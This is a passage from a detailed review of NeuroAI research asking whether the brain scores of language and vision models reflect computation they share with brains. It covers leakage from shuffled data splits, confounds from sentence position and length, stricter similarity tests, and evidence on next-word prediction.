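Comparing models by brain score relies on the assumption that the best-fitting model is the one most like the brain. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this assumption by creating data for which they knew the right answer. The study concerns vision models and human behaviour, not language or brain recordings, but it uses the same kind of linear fit as an encoding model.

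The human data were 4.5 million judgements in which a person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of the network's final layer that best predicted these choices. If S is the similarity of two transformed images, the predicted probability of picking image a from a, b and c is

exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

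Image a is the likely choice when b and c resemble each other. The number T sets how random the choices are, and the researchers adjusted it until the simulated answers varied as much as real people's.

The researchers then used each fitted network in place of a human to generate artificial choices. They refitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices held out from the fit. Guessing would identify the network that had generated the choices 5% of the time. The method identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices to learn from, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were also systematic, because the method repeatedly picked one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, when other networks had produced the data.

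Giving every network the same number of features didn't help. The main cause appears to be the linear transformation, which moves each network's similarities towards the human ones and so removes some of the differences between networks. With less flexible fits, Avitan and Golan identified the right network more often, but all the networks predicted people's real choices less well. A researcher who always picks the highest-scoring method will therefore tend to pick one that is bad at telling models apart.

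We don't know how far this applies to brain scores. Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how serious the problem is for neural data. Each judgement is one of three options, whereas a brain recording contains many continuous signals. In one respect, the problem is worse in real studies, because the true model, the brain itself, is never among the candidates.

Researchers can also test a correlation by intervening. De Varda and colleagues found that the amount of text a reasoning model writes before answering predicts how long people take over the same problem, and inferred that the two reason in similar ways. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made one of OpenAI's open models write more, less or no reasoning, and its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model may still do more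 internal work on harder problems, but the length of its text is a poor measure of that work. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model writes more on harder problems because it imitates training examples, in which harder problems come with longer solutions.

### Reasons to expect similar solutions

A network can have hidden states arranged in the shape of an elephant, but no one has reported a network that developed them through ordinary training. The question for models and brains is how much their representations vary independently of their computations in practice.

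A network trained on both questions resembles one trained only on the easy question because both compute the easy answer. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed a network's activity in the direction associated with the easy answer, they could flip that answer for every input without changing any hard answer, so the network uses that signal to produce the easy answer. By the same reasoning, a good brain score may well reflect some shared computation, but it can't show how much else the brain computes.

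A more ambitious reply is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins set out in 2024. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both do a hard task well are likely to resemble each other. For example, the XOR networks agree on the four inputs in their task, but their simplest versions with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, would disagree on values in between. If X and Y were both 0.5, Network 1 would output 1 and Network 2 would output 0. A task that also specified the answer for that input would rule out at least one of them.

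Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle. They assume that a linear map takes one network's values to another's at two neighbouring layers with ReLU units between them. Each unit's response bends at zero, and a linear map can't create or remove a bend. So wherever a unit's bend affects the next layer, the other network must have a unit that bends in the same place. If the task requires at least m such units in a layer of d units, then at least m/d of the layer's units have a one-to-one match. For example, if a task requires at least 600 such units in a layer of 768, at least 78% of the layer's units have a match.

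A second theorem shows that if two networks agree at the final layer up to a linear map, and neither has redundant units, then their earlier layers match too, except for weight settings that a random choice would never produce. In transformers, the proof gives only linear matches between hidden states, though one-to-one matches exist inside the attention step and the step after it.

If the theorem's conditions held for a language model and a brain, it would come close to proving that they share computation. But the theorem assumes that the two systems already produce the same output, and researchers disagree about whether a listener and a language model do the same task. The condition about redundant units is also hard to meet. In the simple network with two questions, at most two dimensions of the last layer can affect the answers, so nearly everything else in that layer is redundant. Yamins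 and Nayebi list whether models and brains are minimal as an open question, but they speculate that brains are close to minimal because this saves energy.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models train on different tasks and one learns from images and another from text. The researchers expect convergence because larger models can reach more of the possible solutions, training on more tasks rules out more of them, and networks are inherently biased toward simple ones. A brain that learned about the same world might arrive at the same statistical model.

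Researchers still disagree about whether models converge in this way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that similarity scores rise with network size for purely statistical reasons. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, though models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can itself cause this disappearance when applied to the best-matching pair of layers, so convergence in overall geometry remains possible.

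The evidence from brains is also mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis. But one of those studies found that larger models had no advantage after it controlled for the length of their hidden states, and another found that models trained on 100 million words matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions.

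Even if the hypothesis is right, it is mostly a claim about content. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they resembled each other mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The study concludes that the models share a representation of the input but not the process that turns it into an answer. Models with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so at least some of the similarity comes from the transformer design rather than from training.

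### Stricter tests of similarity

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a standard for calling a model brain-like. Researchers choose a measure of similarity and use it to compare the brains of different individuals with each other and with the model. The model passes if it differs from the brains no more than they differ from each other, and if its behaviour passes a similar test. In the visual cortex of monkeys, current models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, but in one frontal area they fall far short.

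Feather and colleagues say that comparing internal activity tests similarity at Marr's algorithmic level. The two-question experiments give reason to doubt this, because networks trained on several easy questions matched networks trained on hard questions better than the hard-question networks matched each other. If the hard-question networks stood in for brains, an easy-question network would pass the comparison without being able to answer any hard question. The behavioural test would reveal this failure, but researchers may have no behaviour to compare when they test a model of only one brain region, which Feather and colleagues allow.

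The standard may also be too low for language. Lampinen and colleagues point to evidence that people share only a few dimensions of their brain responses to language, and that these dimensions leave out most of each person's reliable activity. A model could therefore match people as well as they match each other and still miss much of what each brain does. Small studies also make the standard easier to meet, because a model passes when researchers find no statistically significant difference.

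In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) add the requirement that a model layer matching a brain region should also show that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. They used fMRI recordings from ten people who watched about a thousand three-second videos. For each visual region, they measured how similar its activity in one person was to the activity of every visual region in another person. These similarities make up the region's alignment pattern. For example, V1, the first visual area of the cortex, should resemble its neighbours more than it resembles distant regions, and a model layer that matches V1 should do the same. A layer that predicts all regions equally well may be a useful predictor, but it is a poor model of V1.

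The alignment patterns were stable across people, and in some regions, mostly early ones, they also agreed with the brain's physical wiring. The researchers compared 47 vision models with the brain. On ordinary regression scores, the best models did at least as well as another person's brain in almost every region, but no model matched the alignment patterns as well as another brain did. Meta's V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores but did poorly on the patterns for most regions.

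At least for today's vision models, these results are hard to reconcile with Yamins and Nayebi's claim that the choice of measure matters little when tasks are hard enough. Höfling and colleagues suggest that models and brains may share general-purpose representations of natural scenes but solve the tasks themselves differently. They also cite evidence that vision models no longer match the brain more closely as their performance improves, contrary to what contravariance would predict.

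A model could match the patterns and still derive the information in each region differently from the brain. The test is more useful for ruling models out than for confirming them, but the study covers only vision, so it can't rule out any language model.

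## Brain scores that come from simpler properties of the stimulus

A good brain score may not reflect shared information about language. The model's activations and the brain's responses may both vary with something simpler, such as a sentence's length or its place in a passage. Or researchers may have tested the regression on data too similar to the data they fitted it on. Hadidi and colleagues found both problems when they re-analysed the three datasets from Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 study.

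### How a shuffled split leaks information

In the dataset where the models scored best, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner, with a new sentence every 8 seconds. Schrimpf and colleagues used a shuffled split, which divides sentences between fitting and testing without regard to passage, so the regression could be fitted on the first and third sentences of a passage and tested on the second. A contiguous split holds out whole passages, or whole stories in datasets where people listened to stories.

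Brain recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other only partly because of the text, since much brain activity has nothing to do with the task. In an earlier preprint from the same group, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) point out that a shuffled split lets a regression exploit any activity that persisted while someone read a passage. If a reader was restless throughout one passage, the responses to its first and third sentences help to predict the response to its second, whatever the sentences were about.

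To measure this leak, the group built a set of features that contains no words. It is called OASM, for "orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model". Each sentence gets its own column, and a smoothing step then spreads some of its value to its neighbours in the same passage. A simplified version for two passages of three sentences looks like this:

| Sentence | Column A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
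| A1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose B2 is the test sentence and a voxel responded to B1 and B3 at 0.6 and 0.3 above its average. With almost no ridge penalty, the regression's prediction for B2 is two-thirds of the sum of those two values, or 0.6 above average, which will often be a good guess. If the researchers hold out all of passage B, the last three columns contain only zeros in the training data. The regression then gives them no weight and predicts the average for every sentence in B, so OASM's score is zero by construction.

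With shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. It also accounted for most of the variance that GPT2-XL explained: over 80% in the passage dataset, over 50% in the ECoG dataset and nearly 100% in the story dataset. With contiguous splits, OASM scored zero, while GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero.

Some of the activity that OASM predicts is probably a response to the text, because sentences from one passage share a topic. With a shuffled split, researchers can't separate that part from the rest.

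The leak also changes which parts of a model look most brain-like. In the passage dataset, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, and its middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Across its 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens of a sentence. A study that used a shuffled split to pick the best layer would have picked one of the worst by the contiguous split. The leak affected the ECoG dataset less, probably because ECoG signals change faster than blood oxygen.

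*LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for encoding models, found the same problem in two larger collections of fMRI recordings from people listening to stories. Shuffled splits gave much higher scores than contiguous ones, and leaving out the samples next to each boundary between training and test data lowered the scores further.

### What was left of the 2021 results

Hadidi and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with contiguous splits and ridge regression on 36 of the original models and some newer ones. GPT-type models no longer did consistently better than BERT-type models or recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time without attention. Models that did well on one dataset didn't reliably do well on another.

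Part of GPT's earlier advantage came from how Schrimpf and colleagues represented each sentence. They used the hidden state of its last token, which in the passage dataset is always a full stop. In a GPT-type model, only the last token can draw on the whole sentence, while in a BERT-type model every token can. Even with contiguous splits, using the last token led GPT-type models to significantly beat BERT-type ones in 51% of pairings, compared with fewer than 10% when averaging or summing over all the tokens.

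The best-known result is that models better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores. This correlation also disappeared among models that use context. It was significant only when the researchers included two static embeddings, which are poor at predicting words and had low brain scores, and two such outliers can produce a correlation that is absent among the other models.

One finding that survived was that models that use context predicted brain activity better than static embeddings did on every dataset. But the hidden states of contextual models also carry information about a word's position, which static embeddings lack, so this result is not good evidence on its own that models and brains share information about words in context.

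### Position, length and word rate

The researchers next built a few features that describe only the position and word count of a piece of text. For the passage dataset, these were the sentence's position in its passage and its number of words. For the ECoG dataset, they encoded only the word's position in its eight-word sentence. For the stories, they were the number of words in each two-second scan and a signal that rises at the start of a story and then levels off.

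These features did as well as static embeddings on the passage dataset, rivalled the contextual models on the ECoG dataset and beat them on the stories. They accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's predictions for ECoG and nearly 100% for the stories and, with static embeddings added, over 85% for the passages. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved the predictions in only 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in none of the regions in the story dataset. Three other models, including one from the Llama family, gave similar results.

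The story figure means little because, once the leak was removed in the 2024 analysis, GPT2-XL did no better on the stories than a regression that always predicted the average.

The passage figure combines two very different kinds of feature. Feghhi and colleagues had earlier added features in order of complexity, separately for the two experiments in this dataset. The numbers are percentages of the variance in held-out brain responses:

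| Features in the regression | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Sentence position and length | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| Adding static embeddings | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| Adding word senses and sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| Adding GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Position and length alone accounted for 39% of GPT2-XL's predictions in the larger experiment and 61% in the smaller one. Adding static embeddings raised these shares to 81% and 90%. Static embeddings carry word meanings, so the part of the score they account for fits quite well with the idea that models and brains share content, but it weakens the case that the score depends on how GPT2-XL combines words in context. Only the part that position and length account for might have no linguistic explanation.

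Brain activity that can be predicted from position alone may still reflect language processing. In the ECoG dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the team that collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. Numbering the words from 1 to 8 predicts this rise whether or not that interpretation is right. Many passages in the fMRI dataset also present their information in a similar order, so position correlates with content. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the brain was responding to position or to aspects of language that vary with it.

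The small datasets also favour simple features. With 243 sentences, a regression can estimate five weights far more accurately than the 1,600 it needs for a layer of GPT2-XL. Ridge regression reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. GPT2-XL might add much more with tens of hours of recordings per person, as Feghhi and colleagues note.

### Why untrained models scored well

The evidence that simpler properties explain brain scores is stronger for untrained models. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken untrained GPT2-XL's high score as a sign that the transformer design is brain-like. But with contiguous splits, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained model predicted in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to these features didn't significantly improve predictions in any voxel, electrode or region.

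Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a network with random weights comes to carry information about sentence length. Each layer of GPT2-XL applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. It turns 1 into about 0.84 and −1 into about −0.16. Inputs that average zero therefore produce outputs with a positive average, in this example 0.34. The sum of the outputs grows with the number of tokens, from about 3.4 for 10 tokens to 6.8 for 20, so a linear regression can predict the sentence's length from it.

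GPT2-XL encodes position even more simply, by adding to each token a list of numbers that depends on the token's place in the text. In an untrained model these numbers are random, but they are the same for every passage. The model's representations of second sentences therefore resemble each other, whatever words the sentences contain.

The RSA check that Schrimpf and colleagues ran on the untrained models can't rule out sentence position or length as the source of the models' brain scores. If hidden states and brain responses both differ more between a first and a fourth sentence than between two first sentences, the tables of differences that RSA compares will correlate.

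### Nastase's reply and the published version

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint of the 2026 article in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (June 2025). He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined the two central findings of the 2021 study. He worried most that readers would take the paper as a judgment on the whole field.

Many groups had never used shuffled splits. Nastase checked a series of papers and found that Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King's group held out continuous stretches of the recording, Alexander Huth's group usually held out a whole story, and Uri Hasson's group, with which Nastase had worked, also used contiguous splits. According to the published article, only one of 28 studies that used other datasets had shuffled its splits.

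He also called the three datasets "oddball". They are small, and two of them consist of short passages or isolated sentences, where a language model's advantage over simple features may be hard to detect. Some of the results also appear in other datasets. Caucheteux and King found that models better at predicting words have higher brain scores in fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG recordings from 95. Antonello and Huth found the same in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories, but they deny that this shows that brains and models share an objective.

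Another objection is that the re-analysis, like the 2021 study, covered only the language network. Researchers pick its voxels for their high response to any sentence, but an encoding model needs voxels whose response differs between sentences. Nastase suggested that position and word rate might predict responses unusually well in the selected voxels, though he didn't know whether they do. He also noted that many fMRI studies since 2016 have already included word rate as a control.

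The published version is more careful and makes many of the changes he requested, although the journal's referees may have asked for some of them too. The preprint's title began *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The article's title says only that spurious alignment "can emerge" from weak methods and neglected confounds, and its abstract adds that many studies avoid these pitfalls. The article also limits its conclusions to the three datasets, lists studies that split their data properly, and describes the evidence on word prediction from other datasets as mixed but leaning positive.

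Some of the methods also changed between the preprint and the article, but the main findings held. The preprint rescaled the features using all the data, which leaks a little information from the test set, while the article uses only the fitting set. The preprint also replaced negative R² values with zero in each voxel, which can hide how badly a model does. The article does this only to each person's average.

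The article doesn't extend the analysis to other brain regions or larger datasets, so it doesn't answer Nastase's central objection. The re-analysis refutes specific claims about particular recordings, but it doesn't show how much of the score in a 20-hour story experiment comes from position or word rate. Position matters in such experiments, at least at the beginning. Antonello and colleagues found a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of their stories and left that part out of the test data.

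### Four tests that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a much stricter standard to other recordings. The study used MEG and two sets of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, all made while people followed continuous speech. Its framework, L-PACT, combines four tests:

- Features from the language model must predict held-out brain activity better than basic properties of the stimulus and better than a range of control features.
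- The model's pattern of similarity to different recording sites must resemble the brain's own pattern. This is close to the test that Höfling and colleagues used for vision.
- Removing one property from the model's features, such as how unexpected each word is, must harm predictions of the matching brain signals more than predictions of others.
- The model's advantage over the controls must be large enough compared with how well brain recordings predict each other.

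Jia made 146 overall comparisons, each for a particular combination of model, dataset, language property and other factors. None passed any of the four tests.

Such a result is informative only if something can pass the tests, so Jia ran positive controls. A simulation with an artificial signal planted in the data passed all four tests. For the second test, Jia also put one brain recording in place of the model and compared it with another. Recordings from different sessions passed on all nine summary measures in one of the electrode datasets. In the other, recordings from different people passed on none. Jia could also detect simple signals, such as the loudness of the speech, in some recordings, but only weakly. In the MEG data, loudness predicted activity with a correlation of 0.027, which was 0.003 more than the best control.

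Most importantly, these checks don't show that a signal of realistic strength would pass the tests. Jia didn't substitute one brain recording for the model in the first or third test, and no positive control used a language-model effect that earlier research had established. The simulation shows that a strong signal can pass, but its planted features predicted the artificial data at 0.99, far better than anything predicts a real brain.

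The first test is also very demanding. Let s be a score on held-out data. The model passes only if

s(model) − max[s(basic properties), s(control 1), …, s(control k)] > 0

Comparing a model with the highest-scoring control favours the controls. Suppose nine controls have a true score of zero and the model's true score is higher by one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are independent, the best control will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above zero by luck, and the model will beat all nine only about a third of the time. Jia reports that no comparison passed overall even with less strict rules for combining the controls, or after leaving out any one type of control, so using the maximum doesn't fully explain the failures.

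Some of the controls contain information about language. Shuffling the tokens keeps the same words, and swapping the layer labels keeps hidden states from the same model. If a model fails to beat these controls, its score isn't evidence that word order or the choice of layer matters, but it could still reflect word meanings. Random numbers and features shifted in time also often beat the model, and losing to those is much more damaging to the claim that the score reflects language.

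The raw scores suggest a simpler reading, that in most cases the models didn't predict brain activity. On the first test, the model's correlation with brain activity was positive in only 35 of 414 comparisons with controls. On the third, its scores averaged 0.02 in one electrode dataset, −0.01 in the other and almost exactly zero in MEG. Jia describes all 146 comparisons as "control-explained", which suggests that the models did predict brain activity and the controls predicted it just as well. Other groups do get positive scores from MEG and electrodes with contiguous splits, so the cause of the low scores may be the data processing rather than the models.

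The study also covered only six models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 came from the MEG dataset, where only one recording session was usable for the second test. Jia says that the result doesn't apply to language models in general, and that strict controls can remove genuine language effects along with spurious ones. Jia later used many of the same controls in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026). L-PACT is more useful as a description of what a strong claim would need than as evidence that models and brains have nothing in common.

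### Removing position and removing language

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion from some of the data that Hadidi and colleagues criticised. Parra used the responses of six people to the 243 sentences of the smaller passage experiment and compared 16 models trained on text with three trained on protein sequences. The best text model, OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 0.65 of the noise ceiling.

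In one test, Parra zeroed the models' positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the text. Scores fell by up to 0.4, with the largest drops in GPT-type models. Parra concludes that the match with the brain depends on sentence structure.

Zeroing the positional encodings would also lower brain scores if those scores reflected a positional confound. For the GPT-type models, Parra averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence. The average encoding of positions 1 to 10 differs from that of positions 1 to 15, so the averaged state contains information about sentence length. Feghhi and colleagues had found length to be particularly important in this same experiment. Zeroing the encodings removes length and word order together. It also runs the models in a condition that never occurred in training, which may damage everything else they compute from the words, so almost any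 account of brain scores would predict a fall. A more informative test would leave the encodings in place, add length and position to the regression, and measure what the hidden states still contribute.

Parra's other main result is harder to explain by position. The protein models scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. Protein models also process tokens in order, so they should have scored higher if length or position were enough. The comparison isn't perfect, because Parra represented each sentence in the protein models by a single special token, and length may be harder to recover from that than from a sum or an average. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that the text models' scores depend on something about the words.

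The language model's advantage over the protein model in predicting brain activity supports shared content with the brain, perhaps only at the level of word meaning, but doesn't show whether they share computation. The protein model's vocabulary consists mainly of letters that stand for amino acids, so it has no usable representation of "dog" or "bank". Static word embeddings would probably have beaten the protein model too.

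Leakage could also produce the gap between text and protein models. Parra divided the sentences into five parts but didn't say whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. If they didn't, leakage would raise the score of any model that gives similar hidden states to sentences on the same topic, which a protein model would not do. Parra's text models often scored highest in their last layers, whereas Hadidi and colleagues found that middle layers did best with contiguous splits. This difference is only a hint of leakage, because Parra also used different brain regions and a different way of combining tokens.

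The scores survived when Parra reduced the brain data to 50 dimensions, and two other measures of similarity also showed a match between model and brain. These remaining checks address the worry that high-dimensional data produce correlations by chance. They don't rule out the effects of length, position or leakage, which would also affect the reduced data and the other measures.

Training on computer code is a closer comparison than training on proteins because code contains many English words. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) attributes the brain-like geometry of hidden states to training on natural language rather than to abstractions learned from code. One of its datasets contains five people's responses to 1,000 sentences of six words each, so the number of words can't contribute to the score. Another is the ECoG dataset with eight-word sentences, where a word's position alone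 predicts much of the activity.

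## Whether both systems work by predicting the next word

The re-analysis by Hadidi and colleagues removed much of the 2021 evidence that brains and language models share the objective of predicting the next word, but it covered only three small datasets. Other groups have argued for this shared objective from larger samples and from recordings fast enough to show brain activity just before a word begins.

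The idea that brains predict is older than language models. According to predictive coding, a theory that neuroscientists first developed for vision, the brain constantly predicts its input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the error to correct itself. Training a GPT-type model looks similar because it reduces the model's error in predicting the next word.

The usual measure of that error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 0.82 has a surprisal of 0.29 bits, and a word with a probability of 0.01 has 6.6 bits. Surprisal theory, which Slaats (2024) traces to work by Hale and Levy in the 2000s, holds that words with higher surprisal are harder to process. A related quantity, entropy, measures uncertainty before the word arrives:

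H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible next words. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.24 bits.

The claim that the brain predicts words may mean only that context makes expected words easier to process. Or it may mean that the brain activates a representation of a word before the person hears it, which researchers call pre-activation. For brains and language models to share an objective, people must have learned language by getting better at predicting words. A chess player can anticipate an opponent's moves without having learned chess by guessing moves, so evidence that the brain anticipates words isn't enough to show that people learned language by predicting them.

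### The podcast experiment

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues made the most detailed case that brains and language models both work by predicting the next word, in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). Nine epilepsy patients with ECoG electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast story without being asked to predict anything. The researchers concluded that the brain and GPT-2 both predict the next word before it begins, compare the prediction with the word that arrives, and represent words in context.

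They first checked how well people can predict this story when asked to. Groups of 50 volunteers saw up to ten words of the transcript at a time and typed the next one. Their guesses were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave that word. The correlation fell to 0.46 when GPT-2 had only two words of context. In 49% of cases, the most popular human guess was also GPT-2's top guess.

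Goldstein and colleagues picked 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere that responded reliably to words. They fitted regressions to predict brain activity from each word's static embedding, with a separate regression for every 25 milliseconds from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it. Predictions were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began but were already above chance 800 milliseconds before it.

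A word's embedding resembles those of its neighbours, so this early signal could have come from the preceding word. To test this, the researchers replaced each word's embedding with a fixed set of random numbers, which identified the word but carried no other information about it. They also removed word pairs that occurred more than once. The early signal remained after both changes. The previous and coming words together also predicted the early activity better than the previous word alone.

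When GPT-2 failed to predict a word, brain activity before the word began matched the word GPT-2 had expected, and activity afterwards matched the word the speaker actually said. The patients may have guessed wrong and then corrected themselves. But brain activity that reflected only the earlier words could also correlate with GPT-2's guess, because GPT-2 computes its guess entirely from those words, which the patients had heard too.

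The evidence that the brain compares its predictions with the input comes from the overall level of activity. Before a word began, activity was higher when GPT-2 was more certain about what would come next (low entropy). About 400 milliseconds after the word began, activity was higher when GPT-2 had found the word less likely (high surprisal). Uncertain contexts tend to produce surprising words, so the researchers measured each relationship while holding the other quantity constant. However, entropy also depends only on the earlier words, so the higher activity before a predictable word may be a response to those words rather than a prediction of the next one.

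Goldstein and colleagues have stronger evidence that the brain represents words in context. Contextual embeddings from GPT-2 significantly predicted activity at 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, including 71 where static embeddings did not. When the researchers averaged each word's contextual embeddings across all its occurrences in the story, the advantage over static embeddings disappeared. Swapping embeddings between occurrences of the same word also made the predictions substantially less accurate.

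The paper describes a random division of words between fitting and testing, which can leak information, although Nastase listed this group among those that use contiguous splits. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same podcast with contiguous splits and still found that contextual embeddings did much better than static ones, so this part of the result doesn't depend on leakage. But it mainly concerns content, since many systems that represent words in context are trained for something other than predicting the next word, such as translation.

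The claim of shared principles is also narrower than the title may suggest. Goldstein and colleagues say the brain probably implements prediction differently, because a transformer processes many words in parallel while the brain takes them largely one by one. They leave open whether the brain uses its predictions to learn language, and they think the brain probably has other objectives too.

### Do better predictors match the brain better?

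Schrimpf and colleagues had compared existing models, which differed in many ways besides word prediction. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022), Caucheteux and King avoided much of this problem by training dozens of small transformers on the same Wikipedia text and testing them at 100 stages of training. The brain data came from 102 people who read isolated Dutch sentences during both fMRI and MEG.

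Models that predicted more words correctly had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. Prediction accuracy also explained more of the variation in brain scores than model size, layer or amount of training did.

Among the best models, however, better prediction no longer brought a closer match to the brain. GPT-type models matched the MEG recordings best when they predicted 43% of words correctly, and the fMRI recordings best at 32%. Those that reached 46% had significantly lower brain scores. Middle layers also consistently matched the brain better than the last layer, which produces the model's prediction. Untrained networks had an average brain score of 0.019 across fMRI voxels, about a third of the highest trained score of 0.056, so part of the match didn't depend on learning to predict anything.

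Comparing stages of training also makes a high correlation easy to get. A model starts out bad at nearly everything, then improves at grammar, word meaning and prediction together. All three abilities would therefore correlate with the brain score even if the brain responded to only one of them.

Hong and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. Larger models had lower perplexity and predicted the ECoG recordings better, up to about 7 billion parameters, where the scores levelled off. The pattern also held within GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain it.

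Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give the regression more variables to use. When Hong and colleagues compressed all the hidden states to the same length, the scores fell, but larger models still scored higher. Larger models therefore probably hold more of the information that brains hold, whether or not next-word prediction is the reason.

The layer that best matches the brain also isn't necessarily closer to the output in a model that predicts better. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, the match peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers. In the largest, which has 20 billion parameters and predicts better, most electrodes had their best match in the first quarter, further from the output.

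### Discovering features without sharing an objective

Antonello and Huth proposed another explanation, which they call feature discovery, for why language models that predict the next word well tend to have high brain scores. To predict well, a model has to pick up many properties of language, such as parts of speech, the topic, and which person a pronoun refers to. A brain has to pick up many of the same properties to understand a story. Models and brains could therefore end up with similar features even if the brain never learned by predicting words.

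Antonello and Huth give an analogy from signal processing. Engineers can estimate which frequencies a signal contains by fitting an equation that predicts each sample from the earlier ones, but prediction is only one way to find those frequencies.

To test the idea, they collected 97 representations of the same text from word embeddings, language models, translation models and programs that label grammar or names. A representation's brain score correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted the next word. They also measured how general each representation was. For each one, they trained a small network to compress static word embeddings into 20 numbers that kept the information needed to reproduce that representation, then tested how well the same numbers reproduced the others. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.864. The two correlations don't differ significantly, so the data fit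 feature discovery and a shared objective about equally well.

Comparing layers within one model gives a more direct test. If some part of the brain represents next-word predictions, the last layer of GPT-2 should explain some activity there that an earlier layer does not. Antonello and Huth found that the ninth layer of the 12-layer version had the highest brain score. The twelfth layer was better at predicting the next word, but when they used variance partitioning, they found that it explained no significant activity beyond what the ninth explained. The ninth did explain some activity that the twelfth did not.

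This result is evidence against only a simple version of predictive coding. The ninth layer also carries information about the next word, so the test can detect only activity that matches what the last three layers add. Antonello and Huth acknowledge that fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect that activity. They also find it plausible that the brain predicts meanings rather than particular words, but they want supporters of this idea to state which measurements would prove it false.

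In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) compared which preceding words matter for predicting the next word and which matter for predicting brain activity. They estimated how much each input word contributed to a language model's error in predicting the next word, and to a regression's error in predicting brain activity from the same model's hidden states. The main data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* during fMRI.

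For each task, the researchers took the smallest set of words that accounted for 10% of the total contribution. They then divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either. The result was only about 0.1 to 0.2, though above chance. If each set had ten words, two words in common would give 2/18, or 0.11. Next-word prediction relied more on grammatical cues and on words at the beginning or end of the context, while brain prediction relied more on word meanings and on parts of the story such as characters and actions.

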